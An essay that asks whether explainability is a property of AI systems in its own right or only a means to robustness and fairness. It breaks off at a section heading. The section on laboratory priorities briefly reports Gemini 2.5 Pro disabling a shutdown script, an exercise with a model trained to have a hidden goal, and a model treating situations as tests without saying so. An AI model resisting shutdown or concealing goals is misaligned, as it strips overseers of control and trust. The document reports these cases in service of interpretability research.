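# Is explainability a property of AI systems in its own right, or only a means to properties such as robustness and fairness?

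## The question, its terms and three senses of "independent"

An AI system is explainable, roughly, if someone can be given explanations that make them understand it. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, calls explainability a "property of an AI system" that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. Official lists of what makes AI trustworthy treat it similarly. For example, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists "explainable and interpretable" alongside "valid and reliable" and "fair".

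The other properties on such lists have fairly concrete meanings. Accuracy is how close a system's outputs come to the truth. Robustness means that the output stays the same, or stays correct, under a specified set of changes to the input or the setting. Engineers assess fairness with statistics that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups or between similar individuals. Once someone has chosen the test cases, the changes and the groups, each of these can be calculated as a number. Explainability also seems to require that a person ends up understanding.

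Critics therefore doubt that explainability is the same kind of property as the others on the list. Some point to the lack of a single mathematical definition. Some suspect that the word often stands in for accuracy or some other quality, and others hold that people want explanations only to check something else. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that "interpretability" and its cognates lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is often a means to a further end such as justification or non-discrimination. The rest of the critical case comes from other writers, and some of the criticisms could be right even if others are wrong.

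### Trained models and a small loan rule

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes an input and returns an output. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) distinguishes this function from the algorithm that tunes its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to improve the function's performance on a task, measured by a chosen criterion. Leblanc calls the function a "predictor", while most writers call it a "model". If a bank wants to automate lending, for example, the inputs are facts about each applicant, called features, and the output is "approve" or "refuse". The algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the records of past loans as closely as possible.

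The resulting decision rule is stored in the model's parameters, and nobody writes it out. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and a bank employee who can see all of them may still have no idea why the model refused somebody. ISO/IEC makes the same point in a note in the draft it circulated in March 2025, which explains that access is not enough because a structure of millions of parameters does not usually hold a decision process in an intelligible form.

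Most of the difficulties appear in a much smaller case. Suppose a bank approves a loan for anyone who has a stable income or a guarantor (a person who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the decision is the larger of two numbers, one for income and one for guarantor. Of the four possible kinds of applicant, the bank refuses only the one with neither.

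An applicant with both a stable income and a guarantor would still be approved if she had only one of them. Neither was necessary for her approval, although either was sufficient. We could say the bank approved her because of her income, because of her guarantor, or because she had at least one of the two, and each explanation has some merit. The difficulty of choosing between them cannot be due to secrecy or complexity, since the whole rule fits on one line.

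### The basic vocabulary

Interpretability is how far a person can understand a model directly. Leblanc, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, adds that it always depends on the person and the task, and that the person has only the model itself to go on. The loan rule is about as interpretable as a model can be. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used survey, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) describe interpretability as passive, the degree to which a model already makes sense to an observer, and explainability as active, involving some action or procedure meant to clarify the model.

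Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) observe in *Interpretability and Explainability* that many authors ignore the distinction between the two terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system to a person "in understandable terms", which combines the two notions. ISO/IEC concedes that the field's terminology is inconsistent and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term.

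A post-hoc explanation is an explanation of a model produced after training, usually with a separate method. If a neural network had learned exactly the loan rule, its parameters would mean nothing to a loan officer, but she could test it on all four kinds of applicant and write down the rule. The network would then be explainable without being interpretable. This works only because there are so few kinds of applicant. Thirty yes-or-no features would allow more than a billion, so practical methods have to sample and simplify, and the resulting explanations can be wrong.

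Feature attribution is a kind of post-hoc explanation that scores each input feature by its importance to the output. For the applicant with both an income and a guarantor, a method that deletes one feature at a time and checks whether the output changes would give both features zero. A method that divides the importance equally would give each a half. But it would also give each a half under a stricter rule that requires both an income and a guarantor, so one cannot tell from the scores alone which rule the bank is using. Leblanc repeats a comparison in which Rudin and colleagues make a similar complaint about image models: an estate agent tells a client that the price of a house came from the roof and the backyard, but never explains how.

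A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For our applicant, that change is losing both her income and her guarantor. For an applicant who has neither, there are two equally small changes, because gaining either a stable income or a guarantor would have turned the refusal into an approval. In *Position*, a call for firmer foundations in the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) cite counterfactuals as a type of explanation with a precise objective. They also warn that a counterfactual can describe a model perfectly and still have no practical use, for instance when it requires a change in the applicant's age.

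An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model actually does. "Your stable income was enough for approval" is faithful to the loan rule. "Without your stable income we would have refused you" sounds just as reasonable but is false for this applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as usually necessary and rarely sufficient. They allow an exception where a user only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output.

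The target of an explanation is the particular thing it is meant to help people understand, such as one decision or one pattern of errors (philosophers call this the explanandum). Its audience is the people it is for, given their knowledge and abilities. Its purpose is what those people will do with the understanding. The applicant wants to know about her own case, perhaps to plan her next application. A developer at the bank may want to find out why the model goes wrong on a whole class of customers, so an explanation that serves one of them may be useless to the other.

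### Three questions in one

People who argue over whether explainability is an "independent" property, or a property "in its own right", are often answering different questions.

In one sense, explainability is independent if it can be defined without mentioning accuracy, robustness, fairness or the other items on the list. The ISO/IEC definition appears to pass this test, because it mentions only an audience, reasons and behaviour. But it relies heavily on "comprehend" and "reasons", and agreed formal accounts are hard to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and nine years later Moshkovitz and colleagues still find no consensus on what counts as an explanation. Krishnan goes further, concluding that without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can assess whether some technical feature of a model supplies a formal definition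 of it.

A weaker complaint, often made alongside this one, is that explainability depends on the audience. This is generally accepted. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition, and Moshkovitz and colleagues decline to treat explainability as a property of the model alone. But having to specify an audience to define explainability does not mean having to specify fairness or accuracy too. Robustness also requires further specification. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, divides it into robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. The next three sections address this question of definition, covering how people use the word "explainability", the definitions of robustness and fairness, and mathematical definitions of explanation. A later section, on explanation as a capacity with a stated target, returns to it.

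Another question is whether explainability varies separately from the other properties in real systems. Properties with separate definitions can still vary together, as people's height and shoe size tend to. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, interpretability helps people detect and correct bias, and it can draw attention to small changes in the input that would alter a prediction. If developers regularly acted on what they saw, the more interpretable systems might well be fairer and more robust.

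Leblanc accepts that interpretability gives insight into a model's limits, but denies that it implies fairness, robustness or reliability. It yields "clarity, not a guarantee". For example, if people from wealthy families find guarantors more easily, the bank will approve them more often under the loan rule, even though the rule doesn't mention wealth and anyone can read it. Leaving out a sensitive feature does not make a model fair when harmless-looking features carry the same information, and reading the model does not show how those features are spread across the population.

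Interpretability can also differ between two systems whose other properties are the same. The neural network that has learned the loan rule makes the same decision as the written rule for every possible applicant. Its accuracy, robustness to altered inputs and approval rates for each group are therefore identical, but it is far less interpretable. Pairs like this prove that the properties can vary separately. How often and how far they do so in the systems people actually build is an empirical question. Two later sections therefore discuss experiments, one on models and their explanations and the other on people who receive explanations.

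That leaves the question of whether explainability is worth having for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the distinction between intrinsic and derivative value with a chain of "why" questions. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the answer has to be that something "just is" good. That thing has value for its own sake, and the earlier links in the chain derive their value from it. A thing has only instrumental value if its whole value lies in helping to bring about something else.

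The same game works with loans. It is good that the bank can explain a refusal, because the applicant can then spot a wrong entry in her file. That is good because the decision should rest on the facts. In this chain the explanation is plainly a means. It is less clear that every chain runs on like this. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, includes knowledge and understanding, and Moshkovitz and colleagues grant that understanding what a model is doing may itself be the goal. (Even then, one could reply that the value belongs to the understanding, and that explainability is only the way to get it.)

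"Only a means" also leaves open what the end is. A loan applicant who wants an explanation so that she can get approved next year is using it as a means, but her goal is the loan, and that goal need not involve the model's robustness or fairness. So explainability could be valuable only as a means and still serve ends that nothing else on the list serves. The section on the case that explainability is only a means and the next section, on reasons to explain that do not depend on robustness or fairness, discuss the question of value. The experiments with people are also relevant, because explanations have little value as a means if they don't achieve their intended ends.

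The three answers need not agree, and they seem to differ for robustness. If robustness means that the output doesn't change when the input does, a lending rule that rejects every applicant is perfectly robust, but no bank would want it. People want robustness because they want good decisions to stay good when the data are noisy or conditions shift, and *Lost in Vagueness* accordingly treats performance as what must remain stable. So robustness has workable definitions and engineers can measure it separately, but its value seems to derive from the value of good decisions. If so, proving that explainability is only a means would not be enough to distinguish it from robustness.

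The same separation shows why the ISO/IEC specification does not contradict itself when it defines explainability as a property of a system and also states that its overarching goal is to evaluate whether AI systems are trustworthy. The definition concerns what explainability is, and the goal concerns why people want it. If explainability could not be defined, the other two questions would likewise remain open. People can tell that the one-line loan rule is easier to understand than a network with a million parameters, and can have good reason to care about that difference, without being able to define it.

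## How researchers and developers use the word "explainability"

Researchers have long called some models more interpretable than others without agreeing on what the word means. After reviewing the literature, Lipton (2016) concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the term was ill-defined, rather than having a shared definition that nobody had written down. Statements about how interpretable a model is might therefore only sound scientific. The paper applies "interpretability" both to models that people can read and to explanations produced afterwards, so its criticism covers "explainability" too.

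### Why people wanted interpretable models

Lipton found various reasons for wanting interpretable models in the papers he reviewed. Some researchers wanted grounds for trusting a model, and some wanted clues about causes, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer. Others wanted to know whether a model would work in unfamiliar conditions, or to give human decision-makers more information than a prediction alone. Worries about discrimination also led to demands for interpretable models.

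A model can satisfy one of these wishes and fail another. Lipton recalls a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. This was correct on the hospital records because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would give those patients less care, and the prediction would stop being true. Someone who understood the model completely could still have missed the reason for the pattern, which lay in how doctors had treated patients.

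Lipton finds that, whatever their motive, people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. An employer who automates hiring, for example, wants productive staff but also wants the choices to be ethical and legal, and ethics and legality are hard to write into the quantity that the training algorithm maximises. On this view, interpretability is partly a stopgap for goals that nobody has managed to formalise. Lipton suggests that richer measures of performance could partly replace interpretability, but is less hopeful about fairness, where people struggle to define success precisely.

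The techniques vary as much as the motives. Some aim at transparency, an understanding of how the model works. This could mean grasping the whole model at once, giving a meaning to each of its parts, or understanding the algorithm that trained it. Other techniques produce post-hoc explanations, such as a sentence, a picture of the image regions that mattered, or a list of similar past cases. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later drew much the same distinction between passive interpretability and active explainability.

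People who ignore the difference can end up contradicting themselves. It is tempting to say that human decision-makers are interpretable, since they can explain what they did, while neural networks are black boxes. But nobody can trace a loan officer's decision through her brain. She is interpretable only in the sense that she can give an explanation afterwards, and a neural network with a post-hoc method attached can do that as well. (Her explanation may also be false. Lipton mentions admissions decisions that officials put down to "leadership" or "originality" and that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.)

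Lipton's argument about trust comes close to making explainability redundant. If trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, a developer can check its performance by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. If the model is accurate enough, the developer can trust it, and an explanation would add nothing.

The argument works only for that meaning of "trust", and Lipton lists others. A person may feel more at ease with a model she understands. Or she may be deciding whether to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails on cases that people find easy, there is a reason to keep a person in charge. A developer could measure this too without any explanation, by comparing the model's errors with people's. Developers have more trouble being confident about conditions that differ from those of the test, because they can only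 test the changes that somebody has thought of. An explanation might help here, because a doctor who reads that asthma lowers the predicted risk learns of a problem that no test on the old records would show.

### A count of papers and a survey of practitioners

Ten years after Lipton's paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues counted how often researchers define what they are trying to achieve. They searched abstracts from three large machine learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, although their table of results also includes ICLR 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining machine learning models, and then to answer a fixed set of 20 questions about the 617 that remained.

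It classed 77% of the papers as proposing a new method. Only 11% claimed to formally define explainability or interpretability. Roughly 20% emphasised theory, but the theory mostly concerned side issues. More than half (56%) claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful, while 11% included a study with human participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has reversed the natural order of research by building methods before settling what they should achieve.

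These figures come from a language model's record of what papers claim, and a paper that claims to contain a definition may contain a bad one. To check the coding, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the language model on 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors at that rate would not change the finding that most papers propose new methods, but they matter more for the small percentages. If the language model wrongly credited one in twenty of all the papers with a formal definition, nearly half of the 11% would disappear. It may just as easily have missed definitions. Still, the share was low at every conference, ranging from 7% to 16%.

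The low share of user studies applies to machine learning conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out human-computer interaction conferences, and they note that user studies are more common in that field. Also, a paper without its own definition may be relying on someone else's. That would be reasonable for counterfactual explanations, whose objective is already precise, but less so for feature attribution, which has no agreed formal definition, or for methods that look for human-understandable "concepts" inside a model. Almost a third of the papers were about explanations in terms of concepts, and the field has not settled what a concept is.

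Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, asking each about a recent project. Respondents could choose several answers to many of the questions. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to enhance trust, and 18 wanted to debug a model. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations. These goals have different targets, since studying patterns in data means using the model to learn about the world, while debugging means learning about the model itself.

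The respondents reported 40 distinct methods. Feature attribution was the most popular type, but its 24 users had used 16 different versions of it. Among their reasons for choosing a method, 18 respondents cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity and ten cited rigorous research. To check the results, 15 compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks, 12 used quantitative measures and four ran user studies. Eight either did not check faithfulness or assumed it because the explanation matched their expectations.

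Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. Yet 26 found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. If everyone answered both questions, at least seven people found the methods helpful without knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

Those seven or more could still be right. A developer may get an idea from a dubious explanation and confirm it by other means, such as correcting the training data and seeing the errors vanish. These respondents could also be fooling themselves, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood and misused. The survey does not show which is the case. Its sample is small, and the share of satisfied users is probably too high because people who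 found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the reply that none of this is unusual, since deep learning also developed its methods before its theory. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks, and that explanation research has no such signal. This seems to me to describe the papers they surveyed accurately, but it is an argument about measurement.

 

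A field can lack a good way of measuring progress and still be studying something real.

### What the word stands in for

*"Explanation" Is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is little agreement on what counts as an explanation, and that the explanations systems produce therefore often differ from the ones users need. Everyday words can still be useful in research, but they cause problems when an argument uses one meaning in its premises and another in its conclusion.

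Clear examples of "explainability" used to mean a model's accuracy are hard to find, although some critics say that is what the word really means. If they were right, the list of trustworthy properties would contain the same item twice. Lipton's argument about trust comes closest to this usage, but it needs two steps: people want explanations in order to trust a model, and trust is confidence in its performance. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues also links the two, counting "improving model performance" among the practical benefits that a paper on explainability might demonstrate. Accuracy there is something the explanation helps to bring about rather than the meaning of "explainability".

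Researchers and developers much more often judge explainability by how accurately the explanation describes the model, which is called faithfulness. "We refuse everyone" is a faithful explanation of a lending model that rejects every applicant, even though the model is useless. A very accurate model can also come with a false explanation. So showing that an explanation is accurate does not show that the model is accurate, or the reverse.

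Moshkovitz and colleagues use the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram to illustrate why faithfulness is rarely enough. A radiologist who has already seen the lesion may learn nothing from the map about the diagnosis or what to do next. Researchers also use several tests of faithfulness for such maps. These tests measure different things, and a method can pass some and fail others.

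Some explanations are called explanations only because they look convincing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper reports that several families of explanation methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose parameters are still random. Such networks have learned nothing, so a plausible explanation of what they have learned must be wrong. They would still count as explainable if "explainable" only meant that someone can produce a convincing explanation.

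Using "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms is often harmless, but it can mislead when evidence about one is applied to the other. Moshkovitz and colleagues set out to study explainability in the sense of post-hoc methods, which they explicitly distinguish from models that people can read directly, but they searched for both words to avoid missing papers. On average across the conferences, the language model classed half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanation. The headline percentages therefore combine the two. Similarly, evidence that post-hoc explanations are unreliable is a reason not to use them to explain a neural network, but it doesn't apply to the one-line loan rule, which needs no separate explanation that could be wrong.

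Simplicity is a more tempting substitute for explainability, because a computer can calculate it. In the strictest sense that Lipton discusses, a model is transparent if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. That suggests that an interpretable model is a simple one, so one could measure interpretability by counting rules, or the branches of a decision tree, without asking anyone what they understood.

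Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so a model's type is a poor guide to how easy it is to follow. Even a short formula can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems, which affect both a person's risk and their chance of having been vaccinated. A reader who sees only a positive weight might conclude that the vaccine causes flu. Treating explainability as simplicity therefore makes it seem easier to define than it is, because simplicity doesn't measure what the reader comes to understand.

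Trust is the vaguest substitute for explainability. More than half of the surveyed practitioners wanted explanations to enhance trust, and Moshkovitz and colleagues list "helps trust" as an example of a vague claim about applications. If explainability is whatever makes people trust a system, a reassuring but false explanation works as well as a faithful one. Such trust is worthless unless the system deserves it, but this is an objection to making trust the goal, rather than to explainability. A faithful explanation that made people trust a bad model less would be a success.

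### What the laboratories want explanations for

AI companies call much of this work mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals from their criticism where its main goal is scientific understanding. Two leading laboratories have recently moved away from complete understanding as their main goal.

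In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They now start with a goal that matters for the safety of very advanced AI and choose a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. Proxy tasks are meant to supply the kind of signal that Moshkovitz and colleagues find missing.

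The change grew partly out of disappointment with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a small number of active features that people can hopefully interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them and tracked how closely the features reproduced the original activity, but could not tell how a given error affected anyone's understanding of the model. They learned more by testing predictions. For example, they expected a classifier built from readable features to be more robust to data unlike its training data, but it mostly wasn't.

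Nanda and colleagues still count understanding as a possible task, provided that it is testable and serves the larger goal. In one exercise they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and then challenged colleagues to discover it. The team also investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and hypothesised that the behaviour came from a conflict between two instructions, one to finish its maths problems and one to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had explained the behaviour and confirmed the explanation without examining the model's internals. They describe such work as something broader than mechanistic interpretability, and say that "semantics are unimportant here".

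Some readers objected to this approach. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact will miss the most important breakthroughs. Nanda and colleagues concede this might be true and say members of their team disagree about it. They reply that many researchers are drawn to curiosity-driven work anyway, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably lean towards practical tasks. Their case also depends on the view that very powerful AI may arrive fairly soon. Their position is a judgement about priorities, and someone could accept it while believing that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

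A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The company's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes catching misbehaviour as it happens, finding its causes afterwards and explaining those causes to the public. One reason for the urgency is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less by reading it. Explanation is mostly a tool in this programme, but understanding remains an aim, and the team's plans still include basic science on how models think and generalise.

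Anthropic's research also uses the word "explanation" broadly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. They call these descriptions explanations. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, although tests showed that they became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. These descriptions can report what information is present inside a model, which is different from the reason for a decision that the loan applicant asks for.

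Others are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it being true. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) start from a similar view of neurons but ask what they are useful for. They found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that has labelled examples and cares only about detection would therefore usually do better with a classifier, even if the neurons are easier to understand.

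## How robustness and fairness are defined

Robustness and fairness each have several mathematical definitions, and the same model can meet one definition of a property and fail another. Critics often assume that both properties are easier to define than explainability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim remarked in 2017 that researchers had already formalised their criteria for fairness and privacy. The confusion over "explainability" would matter less if all three were equally hard to define.

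### Robustness to small changes

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define robustness at a single input. A model f is robust at an input x, within a distance r, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

This is called local robustness because a model can have it at one input and lack it at another. In the loan rule from the first section, let the distance between two applicants be the number of features on which they differ, and let r be 1. The rule is robust for an applicant with both a stable income and a guarantor, who stays approved after losing either one. It isn't robust for the other three kinds of applicant, since one change can reverse each of those decisions. If the bank worries only about mistakes in the income field and lets nothing else vary, the same rule is robust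 for everyone with a guarantor, which is two of the four kinds of applicant.

Local robustness concerns stability, not correctness. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong at x can be provably wrong throughout the neighbourhood of x. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the probability that the model is both correct and robust at a randomly drawn input. When r is zero, this equals ordinary accuracy. So robustness, as usually measured, is not wholly independent of accuracy.

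Other definitions look at the model's scores for each possible answer, not just its final choice. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) compared several of them in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, using small networks that classify pictures of clothing and road signs. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every possible change within the distance. For one clothing network, the correct answer kept the highest score on 34% of the test images, and the scores moved by no more than a fixed amount on 100%. The change in the scores stayed within a fixed multiple of the change in the input on 0%. This last requirement is stricter because it allows the scores almost no movement when the input changes very little. The same network was therefore completely robust, partly robust or not robust at all, depending on the definition.

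Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three tests for a changed input: whether the prediction differs from the model's prediction on the original input, from the true label of the original input, or from the true label of the changed input. The last seems closest to what people care about, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that it is usually impossible to measure, since nobody has labelled the changed inputs. The three tests agree if the model classified the original input correctly and the change does not alter the true label.

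In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested changes that do alter the true label. They used a model that classifies handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, the model was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original label after any change of at most 0.4 to each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for changes within that limit that made human labellers see a different digit. The model agreed with the labellers on only 60% of the images that an automated method produced, and on 12% of those that people edited by hand. The guarantee still held, because the model kept its original answer even though the digit had changed.

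A smaller radius would not necessarily solve the problem, because some meaningless changes to an image are large when measured in pixels and some meaningful ones are small. An ideal distance measure would put any image of a 3 closer to every other 3 than to any 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. In practice, someone has to choose an imperfect measure and decide how far to trust it.

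Robustness to one set of changes can even rule out robustness to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) study an artificial task with one strongly informative feature and many weak ones. A model that relies on the strong feature can withstand tiny changes to every feature, but not one large change to the strong one. A model that adds up the weak features can withstand the large change but not the tiny ones. They prove that no model can do better than a coin flip on average across the two kinds of change. The conflict was milder with real images, where training for several kinds of change at once usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training for one.

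### Robustness to shifted data

Engineers also call a model robust if it keeps working when the data it receives in use differ from its training data. An attacker may cause the difference, and *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) also lists sensor noise, weather and gradual drift over time as causes. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) mentions an image model that learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, a shortcut that fails on other backgrounds.

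*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines two forms of shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when a bank starts to receive more applications from people without guarantors. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a recession might cause many people with stable incomes to default. Local robustness does not protect against concept shift. Because the lending model itself has not changed, it is as stable as before, but more of its answers are now wrong.

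Robustness to shifted data therefore needs its own definition. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives one that compares whole distributions of data instead of single inputs. Under this definition, the model's expected loss may exceed a baseline only in proportion to the distance between the new distribution and the original one. The constant of proportionality measures the model's fragility. Someone still has to choose the baseline and how to measure the distance.

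### Fairness measures and the incompatibility theorem

Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants its model predicts will default. Demographic parity requires the bank to refuse the same share of applicants in each group. Equal error rates require each group to have the same false-positive rate (the share of people refused among those who would have repaid) and the same false-negative rate (the share of people given loans among those who would have defaulted). Equal predictive value requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted.

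A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, made the differences between these measures famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the data supported both claims. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Chouldechova proved that when these rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot have both equal predictive value and equal error rates.

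An example with two groups of 100 loan applicants shows why. In group A, 50 people would default, and in group B, 20 would. In each group, the model flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would default, and the bank refuses them | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Would repay, but the bank refuses them | 10 | 4 |
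| All refusals | 50 | 20 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to face refusal as one in group B. Once the other numbers are in place, the bank has no freedom over this. If p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value and TPR the true-positive rate (the share of future defaulters that the model catches), then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

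For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The bank could raise group B's rate to 20% by refusing 12 more of its reliable applicants, but then only half of the refusals in group B would be correct. Demographic parity fails in this example too, since the bank refuses 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem about scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Their first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 default. The second is that future defaulters have the same average score, y, in both groups, and the third is that reliable applicants have the same average score, x, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to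 its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. For group A this simplifies to x = 1 − y, and for group B to 4x = 1 − y. Both equations can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, in which case the model predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. So the three conditions are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

### Attempts to dissolve the conflict

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and Bynum, 2023) relaxes the requirement of exact equality. If the bank accepts small differences between groups, many models can have nearly equal false-positive rates, false-negative rates and predictive values, even when base rates differ moderately. This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. How close these approximations must be is a practical question. *Embracing Contradiction*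 (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the trade-offs were often less severe than the theorems suggested.

Philosophers have questioned whether fairness requires satisfying all the measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Brian Hedden considered eleven statistical criteria and defended only calibration within groups as necessary. If Hedden is right, the theorem does not force anyone to be unfair, because unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Others would reject this conclusion because they see equal error rates as a sign that the people using a model care equally about each group.

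Another reply changes the measures. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, modifies equal error rates and equal predictive value so that they no longer conflict. The modification uses matching, a statistical method that compares people in one group with similar people in the other. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, read this as turning an ethical problem into one of choosing the right statistical technique. I doubt that it removes the ethical problem. If the bank matches applicants on income, it stops counting income differences between the groups as a possible source of unfairness, and somebody has to defend that choice. Our reliable applicant in group A may also want to know why the unmodified false-positive rate no longer matters.

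*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) is more explicit about the judgement involved. It analyses the causes of differences between groups and places demographic parity and predictive parity on a single spectrum. Where a decision-maker should stand on that spectrum depends on "business necessity", the legal idea that some unequal effects are permissible because a business needs the practice that causes them.

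These replies may resolve some of the conflicts, but fairness still has no single definition, and neither does robustness. It is therefore wrong to contrast them with explainability, as is usually done, on the grounds that they each have a single mathematical definition and it doesn't.

### A better version of the contrast

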